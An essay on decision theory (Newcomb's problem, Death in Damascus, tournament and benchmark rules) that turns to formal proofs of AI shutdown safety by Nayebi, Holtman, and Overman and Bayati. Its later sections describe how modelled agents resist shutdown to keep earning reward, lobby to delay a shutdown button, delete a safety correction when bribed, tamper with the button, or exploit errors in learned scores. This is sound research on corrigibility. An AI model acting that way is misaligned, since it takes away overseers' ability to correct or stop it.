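Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A person can take a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
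|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the option. Causal decision theory uses the same probabilities for every option, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If s stands for a state of the world that the agent can't influence, the value of an option X is

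- **Evidential:** Σ P(s | X) × u(X, s)
- **Causal:** Σ P(s) × u(X, s)

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, then under the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Under the causal formula, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the closed box is to be full.

People who favour one box point out that those who take it end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational choices. They can accept that it would be rational to develop beforehand a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

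Their main complaint is that evidential theory recommends managing the news, as the agent did when it built a mechanical arm to press its own shutdown button. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* illustrates this with two boxes. Box L contains $100 or nothing, and box M always contains $10 more than L. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time puts the $100 in L only if he expects L to be chosen. An evidential theorist is choosing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside both boxes. The evidential formula values taking L at $90 and taking M at $20. If Oliver revealed what he saw, the theorist would take M whatever he said, so listening is worth only $20. The theorist would therefore pay $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet and then take L, leaving Oliver an expected $30.

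### Death in Damascus

A different example, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is a problem for causal theory. A traveller must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death is very good at predicting where people will go, and will be waiting in whichever city he expects the traveller to choose. Surviving is worth 1,000 and dying 0.

The evidential formula gives both cities a value of about 0, so the traveller may choose either. The causal formula uses a probability for each place Death might be, and these probabilities depend on where the traveller expects to go. A traveller leaning towards Aleppo should go to Damascus. But deciding on Damascus is evidence that Death is there, which makes Aleppo look better.

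Richard Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that it has chosen that option. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable on the causal formula, but in Death in Damascus neither city is. A theory that allows only ratifiable options would therefore rule out both cities.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce propose that the traveller keep adjusting the probability of each choice until neither city looks better, which happens here at 50 percent each. In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski worries that this replaces a question about what to do with one about what to believe. The traveller has a probability for each city but still has to choose one.

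### A rule for two options

In the next version, which Podgorski adapts from Andy Egan's counterexamples to causal theory, dying in Aleppo is less bad because the traveller's friends and family live there, and being with them is worth 100.

| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Aleppo** | 100 | 1,100 |
| **Go to Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 |

Staying in Aleppo seems clearly better. Evidential theory also favours it, since the traveller can expect 100 there and 0 in Damascus. Causal theory favours Aleppo only if the chance that Death is there is below 55 percent. Arntzenius and Joyce's method ends with a 55 percent probability of staying and 45 percent of leaving.

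Podgorski starts from a rule that compares how far each option falls short of the other if the traveller chooses it. If the traveller stays in Aleppo, Death is almost certainly there too, so the traveller gets 100 and could have had 1,000, a shortfall of 900. If the traveller goes to Damascus, the result is 0 instead of 1,100, a shortfall of 1,100. The traveller will regret either choice but will regret Aleppo less, so by this rule the traveller should stay.

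In general, let V_X(Y) be the causal value of Y once the agent supposes that it has chosen X:

V_X(Y) = Σ P(s | X) × u(Y, s).

The agent should choose X over Y if

V_X(X) − V_X(Y) > V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X).

The rule compares each option's margin over the other, supposing the agent chooses that option. In Newcomb's problem, the margin is +$1,000 for taking both boxes and −$1,000 for taking one, so the rule favours taking both, as causal decision theory does. The agent doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to choose each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the same comparison to Gallow and David Barnett.

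The rule can give a different answer from both older theories. Suppose a predictor fills two boxes based on which one it expects a person to choose. If it expected A, it put $10,000 in A and left B empty. If it expected B, it put $1,000 in B, left A empty and paid $1 million into the person's bank account. A has a margin of $10,000 and B a margin of $1,000, so the rule selects A. Evidential theory selects B, because people who choose B nearly always have the extra million. Under causal theory, the answer depends on what the person expects to choose. Podgorski argues that the only apparent reason to insist on B is that choosing it would be good news about the bank account. This argument against B is consistent with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but anyone who takes one box there has no reason to accept it.

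### A third city

With three options, there are three suppositions and nine values to combine. Podgorski adds a third city, Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother kills every visitor. Death takes a holiday in Aleppo if he expects the traveller to go to Babylon.

| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Aleppo** | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
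| **Go to Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Go to Babylon** | −500 | −500 | −500 |

Babylon is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good whatever Death expects, and better in at least one case. Both other cities are better in every case, so adding Babylon should not change the choice between them.

One way to extend the two-option rule is to compare row totals. With two options this gives the same answer as the rule, because the rule's inequality rearranges into that comparison. Without Babylon, Aleppo totals 1,200 and Damascus 1,000. With Babylon, Aleppo totals 1,300 and Damascus 2,000, so the advice switches to Damascus. The last column repeats the first because Death is in Aleppo in both cases, so the sum counts that possibility twice. The traveller would therefore switch because of where Death would be if the traveller chose Babylon, which nobody would do.

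### Benchmarks

In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood proposes comparing options only within each state of the world. Agents cannot control whether they are in a good state or a bad one, so they should consider how much better or worse each option is than the alternatives in that state. Wedgwood's benchmark for this comparison is the average value of the available options. An option's score is how far it is expected to exceed the benchmark, supposing the agent chooses it.

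The score for each city therefore uses only the column in which Death expects the traveller to go there. This avoids the double counting, and in the table above Aleppo scores −100 and Damascus −200. But one change to the table reverses the advice. In another of Podgorski's cases, if Death expects Aleppo and the traveller sets off for Babylon, Death's helpful sister catches the traveller on the road and delivers them to Death in Aleppo. That raises Babylon's value in the first column from −500 to 100. Babylon is still dominated, but the scores are now

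- **Aleppo:** 100 − (100 + 1,000 + 100)/3 = −300
- **Damascus:** 0 − (1,100 + 0 − 500)/3 = −200
- **Babylon:** −500 − (100 + 1,000 − 500)/3 = −700

Damascus has the highest score when Babylon is an option. Without Babylon, Aleppo and Damascus both have a benchmark of 550, and Aleppo scores higher. Adding Babylon lowers the benchmark to 400 for Aleppo but to 200 for Damascus, because Babylon is worth 100 if Death expects Aleppo and −500 if he expects Damascus.

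The benchmark could also be the highest or lowest value in the column, but with two options this hardly matters. If the benchmark is the average, an option's score is half its margin over the other. If it is the highest value, the score is the margin when that is negative and 0 otherwise. If it is the lowest value, the score is the margin when that is positive and 0 otherwise. None of these benchmarks can reverse the order of two margins, but the highest and lowest can produce a tie, so Podgorski's conclusion that every benchmark ranks two options the same way is slightly too strong. With only Aleppo and Damascus available, both margins are negative, so the lowest-value benchmark gives both cities a score of 0. Wedgwood prefers the average for this reason.

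With three options, a score no longer depends on a single margin, and the benchmarks can contradict each other. These are the scores in the case with Death's sister:

| Benchmark | Aleppo | Damascus | Babylon | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest value** | −900 | −1,100 | −1,500 | Aleppo |
| **Average value** | −300 | −200 | −700 | Damascus |
| **Lowest value** | 0 | 500 | 0 | Damascus |

The highest-value benchmark gives the right answer here because a dominated option cannot raise the highest value in a column. It fails when Death's whole family holds a reunion in Babylon. Going there is worth −1 whatever Death expects, and if he expects Babylon, his relatives will find the traveller anywhere, so all three cities are worth −1. Babylon then matches its benchmark and scores 0, while Aleppo and Damascus score −900 and −1,100 against the highest value, or about −266 and −366 against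 the average. Both benchmarks therefore favour Babylon, even though it is never better than Aleppo or Damascus.

### Which options deserve to be taken seriously?

Wedgwood recognised that bad options could distort the benchmark. People can nearly always do something terrible, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise, and the availability of such actions should not affect a sensible choice.

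Adding a pointless option can reverse the theory's advice. Suppose the person in Newcomb's problem can also leave both boxes and burn $1,000. With a nearly perfect predictor, the average payoff of the three options is about $667,000 if the person takes one box and $0 if the person takes both. Taking one box then beats its benchmark by about $333,000, while taking both beats its benchmark by only $1,000, so the theory now recommends one box instead of both. Adding more equally bad options moves the benchmarks in all the columns towards the same low value, and the theory then ranks the sensible options as evidential theory does.

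Wedgwood's remedy is to exclude dominated options, and options the agent is virtually certain never to choose, before calculating the benchmark. This restores the right answer in Newcomb's problem and in the Babylon cases. Wedgwood argues that the exclusion is principled because a dominated option does worse in every comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies.

Podgorski replies that evidential theory would also get Newcomb's problem right, by causal standards, if it could remove dominated options first. Excluding dominated options also makes the advice change abruptly. Suppose that at the family reunion, being in Babylon when Death expects it is worth −0.99999999999 instead of −1. Babylon is then no longer dominated, so this tiny difference changes it from an excluded option to the only permissible choice.

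The other exclusion could still remove Babylon if the traveller is almost certain not to go there. But the advice would then depend on what the traveller expects to do, which was one of the objections to causal theory.

### Options as voters

These failures have a common structure. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) treats decision rules as voting rules in which the options are the candidates and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option. The self who has chosen Aleppo ranks the cities using what that choice reveals about Death, and the self who has chosen Damascus ranks them differently.

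Briggs proved that no rule for ranking options can always meet two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter considers A at least as good as B, and at least one considers it better, then A ranks above B.
- **Self-sovereignty:** whether A ranks above B depends only on the evaluations of the two selves who have chosen A or B.

With two options the conditions are compatible, because there are no other voters to ignore, and the two-option rule meets both. With three options, the voters can form a majority cycle like the one in the first section:

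| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| **The self who chose A** | C, A, B |
| **The self who chose B** | A, B, C |
| **The self who chose C** | B, C, A |

Voters A and B both prefer A to B. If voter C agreed with them, unanimity would require A to rank above B. By self-sovereignty, voter C's opinion doesn't affect how this pair is ranked, so A must rank above B even if voter C disagrees. Likewise, B must rank above C because voters B and C both prefer B to C, and C must rank above A because voters C and A both prefer C to A. These three requirements form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

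Each rule so far violates one of the conditions. Evidential theory violates unanimity in Newcomb's problem, where both selves prefer taking both boxes. Benchmarks without exclusions violate it in the family reunion case. Summing satisfies unanimity but violates self-sovereignty, because it lets the self who chose Babylon influence the comparison of Aleppo and Damascus.

Letting voters express how strongly they prefer one candidate to another removes some voting paradoxes but not this one, because the conditions apply to the final ranking, however the rule calculates it. Briggs adds that in most decisions the future selves agree, and then all plausible rules give the same result.

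Wedgwood rejects the unanimity condition and compares a good decision to a debate rather than an election. A case is made for each option, and the option with the most persuasive case wins. The reply is coherent, but it is in tension with removing dominated options beforehand, because removing them has much the same effect as requiring unanimity.

Podgorski proved a related result about rules that give every option an overall score. Suppose the comparison of two options' scores depends only on each option's value supposing the agent chooses it and its value supposing the agent chooses the other. Then the comparison can depend only on each option's value supposing the agent chooses it, which is the value evidential theory uses.

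The proof uses a third option that ties with one of the first two. Suppose Death never errs, and add the town of Homs to the choice between Aleppo and Damascus. If Death expects Aleppo or Homs, those two towns are each worth 100 and Damascus is worth 1,000. If he expects Damascus, Homs is worth 0. Under the two-option rule, Aleppo then ties with Homs and beats Damascus, but Damascus beats Homs. No scores fit these results, because Aleppo and Homs would need the same score, and Damascus would have to score both lower and higher than that. A scoring rule can avoid such conflicts only by ignoring the values that make Aleppo and Homs compare differently with Damascus.

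### Deciding by tournament

Podgorski's solution is to stop looking for an overall score. The options compete like teams in a round-robin tournament:

1. Compare every pair of options by the two-option rule and record which one wins.
2. Find the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. This group is called the top cycle.
3. Choose any option in the top cycle.

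In the case with Death's sister, Aleppo beats Damascus (−900 against −1,100) and Babylon (0 against −600), while Damascus beats Babylon (500 against −1,500). Aleppo wins both its matches, so it is the only permissible choice. It also wins at the family reunion, where raising Babylon's value slightly does not change the result of any match.

Adding an option that loses to all the current winners never changes the advice. Each match depends only on the two options in it, so the earlier results don't change, and the winners still beat every option outside their group. The tournament therefore gets this result without the separate exclusion that Wedgwood needed.

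A useful third option can still be the best choice. In an example from Arif Ahmed, the traveller faces the original choice, in which dying is worth 0 in both cities, but can pay a fee of 1 to choose the city by a coin toss that Death can't predict.

| | Supposing Aleppo | Supposing Damascus | Supposing the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
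| **Coin** | 499 | 499 | 499 |

Buying the coin seems obviously right because it makes the traveller unpredictable, but causal theory never recommends it. Whatever probabilities the traveller assigns to Death's location, the values of the two cities average 500, so at least one city is worth more than the coin. Under the two-option rule, the coin falls short of either city by 1, while either city falls short of the coin by 499, so the rule favours the coin in both comparisons.

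For an agent with fixed probabilities, a random mixture is never better than the best option in it. Here the mixture is better under the evidential formula, because choosing to randomise changes what the traveller should believe about Death. If the coin were free, choosing it would also be ratifiable, since given that choice, the coin and each city would be worth 500. With the fee of 1, the coin is worth less than either city given that choice, so it is not ratifiable.

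### What the tournament costs

In a case that Podgorski takes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, a perfect predictor fills three crates:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| **Choose C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A, because anyone who chose A could have had 1 more by choosing B. C beats B for the same reason. A beats C, because A is better by 1,000 for someone who chooses A, and the two are equally good for someone who chooses C. These comparisons form a cycle, so all three options are permissible.

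If only A and B were available, A would be forbidden because B dominates it. Adding C makes A permissible, which violates menu independence. This is awkward for a theory that was meant to preserve the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Podgorski accepts the result as less bad than the alternatives. Hare and Hedden argue that causal theorists must choose C, the only ratifiable option, even though it is certain to yield nothing.

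The tournament also discards the size of each victory. In the crates case, two defeats are by 1 and the third is by 1,000, but step 2 treats them equally. Minimax, the voting method that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, would use those sizes to rule out C and leave A and B tied. The tournament approach is compatible with other methods of picking winners. Podgorski uses the top cycle mainly as an illustration, because it permits more options than any serious rival, and doesn't say which method is best.

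### Paying to change the order

Causal theorists who reject the tournament also face menu dependence. Gallow describes three boxes that contain money or a bill, depending on which box the predictor expected a person to take.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box A** | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| **Box B** | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| **Box C** | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80 percent of the time and makes each of the two possible wrong predictions 10 percent of the time. Suppose box C is unavailable. If the person takes A, A is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = $0 on average, and B would have been worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = $70. If the person takes B, B is worth $0 on average, and A would have been worth −$70. B is better by $70 in both cases, so a causal theorist should choose it, regardless of the rule they use when the two suppositions favor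 different boxes. By the same calculation, C is better than B by $70 when A is unavailable, and A is better than C by $70 when B is unavailable.

Any box that is permissible when all three are available would be impermissible in a choice between it and one of the others. So menu independence fails if at least one of the three is permissible. This failure can occur in a single round, but it requires the third box.

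Adding a later round makes the person in this cycle lose money. Suppose the person asks an assistant to fetch box A, and the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, with C no longer available. B looks $70 better, so the person pays. The same happens to someone who first asks for B and is offered C, or asks for C and is offered A. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help. The box they end up with is worth $0 on average, so they lose $60 on average, though they could have had the same box for free at the start.

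The person would also pay to have the options in a different order. In the first order, they can take A or go on to choose between B and C. They would choose C over B, and A beats C, so they take A. In the second order, they can take B or go on to choose between A and C. They would choose A over C, and B beats A, so they take B. Since B looks $70 better than A, a causal theorist will pay $60 for the second order. But in the first order, the person could have passed up A and then taken B without paying.

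In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can blame their smaller winnings on the predictor, who left them less money. Gallow concedes that this excuse fails here. An evidential theorist facing the same boxes values each at $0, never pays to switch, and ends up $60 better off on average.

### Is the third option really irrelevant?

One of Gallow's two replies is that an option is relevant if it creates a cycle. Adding C to A and B gives a new reason to prefer A to B, because A beats C and C beats B. The choice between A and B is then no longer a smaller version of the choice among all three, so menu independence doesn't apply. Gallow proved that a causal theory can satisfy the principle with this restriction.

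The restriction preserves the principle but weakens it. An observer who has seen a person choose between every pair of boxes still cannot infer what the person will choose when offered all three, because the pairwise choices form a cycle and the restricted principle does not cover cycles.

The other reply, about the lost $60, is that a person who can't commit to a plan is like a series of separate people, each choosing rationally but unable to coordinate. Their combined choices can leave all of them worse off, as when farmers overgraze shared land. Gallow also points out that evidential theorists can end up predictably poorer than causal theorists in other sequences of choices. The reply is a fair answer to the charge that each separate choice is irrational, but the person still loses the money.

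Standard causal theory has a further problem, even without a cycle, because duplicating an option can change its advice. In another of Gallow's cases, box F contains $50 if the predictor expected F and nothing otherwise, while G contains $60 if the predictor expected G and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time. A person who is initially equally likely to choose either box values F at $25 and G at $30, and so chooses G. Now add an exact copy of F that the predictor does not distinguish from the original. If the person gives each of the three boxes the same initial probability, the chance that the predictor expected F or its copy is 60 percent. F is then worth $30 and G only $24, so F becomes permissible. Near-copies had a similar effect in the softmax model and in arguments about power-seeking. The two-option rule avoids this problem because it never uses the person's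 initial probabilities. It gives F a margin of $28 and G a margin of $38, with or without the copy.

### Accepting menu dependence

An old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows why menu dependence looks irrational. A diner who has chosen steak over chicken learns that the restaurant also has fish, and switches to chicken.

Some of these switches are reasonable. In an example that Gallow adapts from Amartya Sen, a guest at the boss's house chooses soda over beer to avoid looking like a drinker. If the boss also offers whiskey, the guest chooses beer, which now looks moderate. Adding whiskey changes what it means to ask for a beer, so the choice between soda and beer is not really the same as before.

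Wedgwood goes further and sees no reason to accept menu independence even when the options stay the same. A person faces only one menu at a time and needs a ranking only for that menu. If an option's value lies in how it compares with the alternatives, changing the alternatives should sometimes change the ranking. Wedgwood does accept a similar principle within a single decision, that a person who considers only some of the available options should rank them in the same order as when considering all of them. Benchmark theory meets this condition as long as the person calculates the benchmark from the full menu.

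This defence leaves open which changes to the menu should matter. Wedgwood agrees that a dreadful option should make no difference, so the theory needs a way to separate dreadful options from serious ones. Podgorski uses the tournament to separate them. A new option can change which of the old ones are permissible only if it is permissible itself, so the third crate can affect the choice between the other two, but Babylon cannot affect the choice between Aleppo and Damascus.

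## Shutdown proofs for larger models and what they assume

Some shutdown proofs cover agents that act many times and can choose from any finite set of actions. Such a proof has to assume something that holds for all the actions at once, so its value depends on whether anyone could make that assumption true of a working system.

### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi's 2025 framework gives an AI assistant five objectives, weighted so that safety always outweighs the task. In the single-round version, the assistant can act, propose an action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. It can also message the human, and each may know things the other does not. The example weights below meet the theorem's conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every nonzero impact score is −0.1 or lower.

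| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Deference** | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 72 |
| **Access to the switch** | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 50 |
| **Truthfulness** | +1 if every sentence is true, otherwise −1 | 41 |
| **Low impact** | 0 if the auxiliary goals are unaffected, down to −1 | 40 |
| **Task** | −1 to 1 | 1 |

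The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. If the assistant waits but lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task, its total is 72 − 41 − 40 − 1 = −10. If it acts or switches itself off, its total is at most −72 + 41 + 1 = −30, so waiting always gives a higher total. Similarly, when the assistant waits, its total is at least 72 if it tells the truth and at most 32 if it lies.

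These comparisons use only the highest and lowest possible scores, so adding actions does not affect them. They also hold when the human makes mistakes. But this assistant defers because waiting earns points, not because it expects to learn anything from the human's answer. The theorem shows that the weights are large enough, but designers must still find scores that measure deference, truth and impact.

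The set of actions does matter for the low-impact objective. Its weight must be more than 2B/|c| times the task's weight, where B is the largest task value and c is the nonzero impact score closest to zero. With c = −0.1, the weight must be above 20. If a new action scores −0.001, the weight must be above 2,000, and the weights ranked above it must rise too. With continuous actions, there may be no nonzero score closest to zero, as with the dial in the section on impact measures. Nayebi's 2026 version suggests rounding every penalty up to a multiple of some fixed amount. This restores the gap between zero and the smallest penalty, but trivial changes then carry a noticeable penalty.

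### Errors in the learned scores

Developers would have to train a system to estimate these scores, so Nayebi also proves a version that allows for errors. Suppose the learned total is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the assistant's choices fall short of the best possible total by at most ε_ctrl. In one round, the chance that it fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

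The Δs are the margins by which safe choices beat unsafe ones. In the example, they are 20, 40 and 2. With perfect planning and an ε_model of 0.01, the limit is 2.3 percent. An ε_model of 0.01 requires high accuracy, since the total can range from −204 to 114.

Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the proof uses the largest error over all possible histories. The difference matters when an optimiser searches a large set. Suppose there are a million possible histories and the learned total is exact for all but one, which it overrates by 100. The mean-squared error is only 0.01, but the largest error is 100, which makes the guarantee worthless. An assistant that compares a few histories will probably never encounter the overrated one, but an assistant that searches all of them will choose it if the error gives it the highest total.

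The formula therefore doesn't include the number of actions, but a longer list can still raise ε_model because it gives more chances for a large error. A small average error would be enough for a quantilizer, because it limits how much more likely any action can become. Nayebi's assistant has no such limit because it maximises its total.

### Many rounds

In the multi-round version, the assistant can use any finite set of commands, including one that creates new agents. Agents created with that command inherit the five objectives by definition. The theorem does not cover an assistant that gets an agent built another way, for example by persuading a person to write the program.

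The proof replaces one unsafe choice with waiting. This gains at least the relevant margin in that round, but it may also change everything that happens later. To allow for the worst case, Nayebi requires each margin to be larger than

2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest possible size of a round's total (204 in the example) and γ is how much each round counts compared with the one before.

This condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The low-impact weight is the smallest of the four safety weights, so M is more than four times as large, while the low-impact margin is smaller than the weight itself. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be below 1. (Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but doesn't account for the other weights having to rise with the low-impact weight.) An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards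 when γ is higher, but clipping every round's total to the same range also limits the margins, so this proof would still require γ to be below 1/2.

A high γ can lead the assistant to resist shutdown. Suppose the human is about to switch the assistant off for good, and the assistant earns nothing for deference once it is off. Preventing the shutdown without permission lowers its total for this round by at most 318, the full range from 114 to −204. Each later round in which it waits earns 72 for deference. With γ = 0.9 and many rounds to come, those later rewards are worth about 72 × 9 = 648. This is more than 318, so the assistant resists shutdown to keep earning rewards for deference. The failure comes from the extra rounds and can happen even if the assistant has only one way to prevent shutdown.

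Small errors also become more serious over time. For T rounds, the limit on the chance of failure includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

which is about 1.1 billion for ten rounds with γ = 0.1. A violation in the tenth round lowers the discounted total by only a billionth as much as the same violation in the first, so an agent can be very nearly optimal overall and still be certain to misbehave late. If there are no errors at all and the condition on the margins holds, the chance of failure is zero for any number of rounds.

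Corrigible behaviour need not be beneficial either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human always approves, so a perfectly corrigible assistant produces an outcome worth −2. For a single round, Nayebi can guarantee a benefit if shutdown is not itself harmful and the human refuses whenever refusing is better. The multi-round guarantee covers almost no cases because it requires every safe history to have the highest possible expected task value and, even then, permits no error. These restrictions come from a loose estimate in the proof and are not evidence that such an assistant would do harm.

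### Checking an agent forever, or for a while

An attacker might overwrite the assistant's objectives, so Nayebi asks whether a program could inspect any agent in any environment and decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this for every agent. For any program P, we can build an agent that does nothing but run P, then violates corrigibility if P finishes. A checker that worked for every such agent could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

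This agent needs only two actions, idling and misbehaving, so limiting the number of actions does not make checking easier. The obstacle is that the checker has to cover every possible agent over unlimited time. Designers can still prove properties of a particular agent that they built to be easy to analyse.

Checking an agent's safety is more feasible over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi's procedure runs the agent repeatedly in simulation, adds noise to protect private data, and outputs "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. With enough runs, this separates an agent that always misbehaves from one that never does. But the formal definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, and an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. Even without the noise, testers would need about three million runs for a 95 percent chance of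 seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs. In the 2026 version, Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what developers should estimate, not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### A safety layer that the agent can remove

An agent with enough options may be able to rewrite its own objectives. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) allows for this by making the agent's reward function part of the world it acts on. The agent's actions are all the sequences of commands it could send to any device or helper that might exist.

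Holtman's running example is an agent that manages a car factory. At each step, it can build ten petrol cars worth 2 each, build ten electric cars worth 1 each, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press a button earlier or later. People press the button after six steps unless the agent's lobbying changes the timing. Once they press it, petrol cars are worth −2 each. Without a safety layer, the agent lobbied to delay the press. In simulations where its lobbying was most effective, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps. With the safety layer, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars, however effective its lobbying would have been.

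The layer is a correction of the kind used in utility indifference, applied when the button is pressed. It subtracts what an agent with the undamaged new reward could expect to earn, which gives the agent a reason to protect its later goal. If the agent let someone damage that goal, it would earn less after the press, but the correction would still subtract the full amount. Holtman's agent therefore doesn't delete its correction when it would gain nothing by doing so, which answers part of the earlier objection to utility indifference.

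Holtman proves that the agent follows the old reward before the button press and the new one afterwards. The proof mainly requires that, in every situation, at least one of the agent's best actions leaves its reward function unchanged. It covers any number of actions, but a single sufficiently attractive action can make that condition fail. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

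A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the cat's price to 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to spend enormous resources guarding against meteorites or to give in to barely credible threats. In another of Holtman's examples, a weasel chews through the agent's wiring and nothing can stop it, so no design could be corrigible in that case. Holtman concludes that some version of the condition "seems unavoidable". The proof therefore depends on an assumption about the options the agent will have in its environment, which is hard to check when the agent has many possible actions.

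The proof also requires the world to respond in the same way whichever reward function the agent has. Holtman could not complete the proof without this condition, so he looked for an action that would violate it. The agent could build a device that sabotages electric car production if the device ever detects an agent with only the new reward. The real agent has the combined reward function, so the device never switches on. But it lowers the amount that the correction subtracts, which raises the agent's total. Holtman's revised correction does not need this condition.

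As with the earlier correction, the designers have to make the button hard to tamper with. In the simulations, the agent pressed or disabled it even when doing so raised car production by only 1 percent. The designers also have to define shutdown broadly enough. A helper that builds only petrol engines could keep running after the button press, because the new reward counts only finished cars. Holtman adds that an agent can meet all the formal requirements and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

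### Two choices on top of many actions

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati handle a large set of actions by leaving the choice among them to a fixed, already trained policy. At each step, this policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to carry it out or ask, while the human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

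By their main theorem, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose by it. The theorem requires a Markov potential game, in which one shared quantity tracks how much each player gains or loses by changing its own policy. Any gain to the agent therefore raises the shared quantity. The human's value is this quantity plus a separate term, which the theorem assumes does not fall when the agent asks less often, so the human's value does not fall either.

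The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments.

When the players share a reward, Overman and Bayati also prove that among the safe pairs of policies, one needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce it further without making the pair unsafe. This requires at least one safe pair and a specification of which actions are unsafe in every situation. With a thousand actions in each of a million situations, that specification would need a billion judgements. Designers could train a classifier to make them, but an optimiser might then find its mistakes.

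Learning may not reach the safe pair. Suppose the agent never asks and the human never oversees. If the agent alone starts asking, it is penalized for asking and the human still lets the action through, while a human who alone starts overseeing has no effect because the agent hasn't asked. Neither gains by changing alone, so this pair is an equilibrium even if every proposed action is unsafe. Overman and Bayati's result that independent learning converges to an equilibrium does not rule it out. Each player has only two options, so the failure comes from the need to coordinate rather than from the number of actions.

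In their experiments, the players did coordinate. In a grid with lava that the original policy had never met, violations fell to zero, and the agent asked and the human oversaw about 28 percent of the time. In a second test, two copies of a language model, Qwen3-30B, played the agent and the human in tasks such as sending emails and making payments. The agent asked 99.4 percent of the time in risky situations and 3.9 percent of the time in safe ones. These results are good evidence that models can learn when to ask if the training rewards already mark the risks, but they provide little evidence about dangers that the designers failed to mark.

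*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) puts nearly all of the difficulty into explicit assumptions. It considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down and which must break out of an inner box to press the button. The attempted proof assumes that any dangerous AI would first pass through a lower level of ability, enough to escape the inner box. It also assumes that abilities grow without large jumps, that the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and that people do not push ahead after the shutdown.

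### Judging a result from a toy model

All these models are simplifications, so their results may depend on details that nobody believes. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins defended a way to check this, called robustness analysis. Modellers derive a result again from different but related models and keep only what holds across them. Levins's slogan was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", as quoted in *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010).

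The philosopher Michael Weisberg describes a result that still holds when a model's assumptions change as a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a certain property follows if a certain structure is present. The off-switch theorem is an example. In a single round, it still holds when the robot's beliefs or the number of possible actions change, as long as the robot shares the human's goal and the human answers rationally. It fails in some variations with many rounds, so the required structure includes the single round.

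Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models with one another is not evidence about the world. Every model in the comparison may be false, and they may agree because they share a mistake. The shutdown proofs by Nayebi, Holtman, and Overman and Bayati all assume that the agent pursues the objectives its designers gave it. Training may instead produce an agent with other goals, and the agreement among the three proofs is not evidence that it won't.

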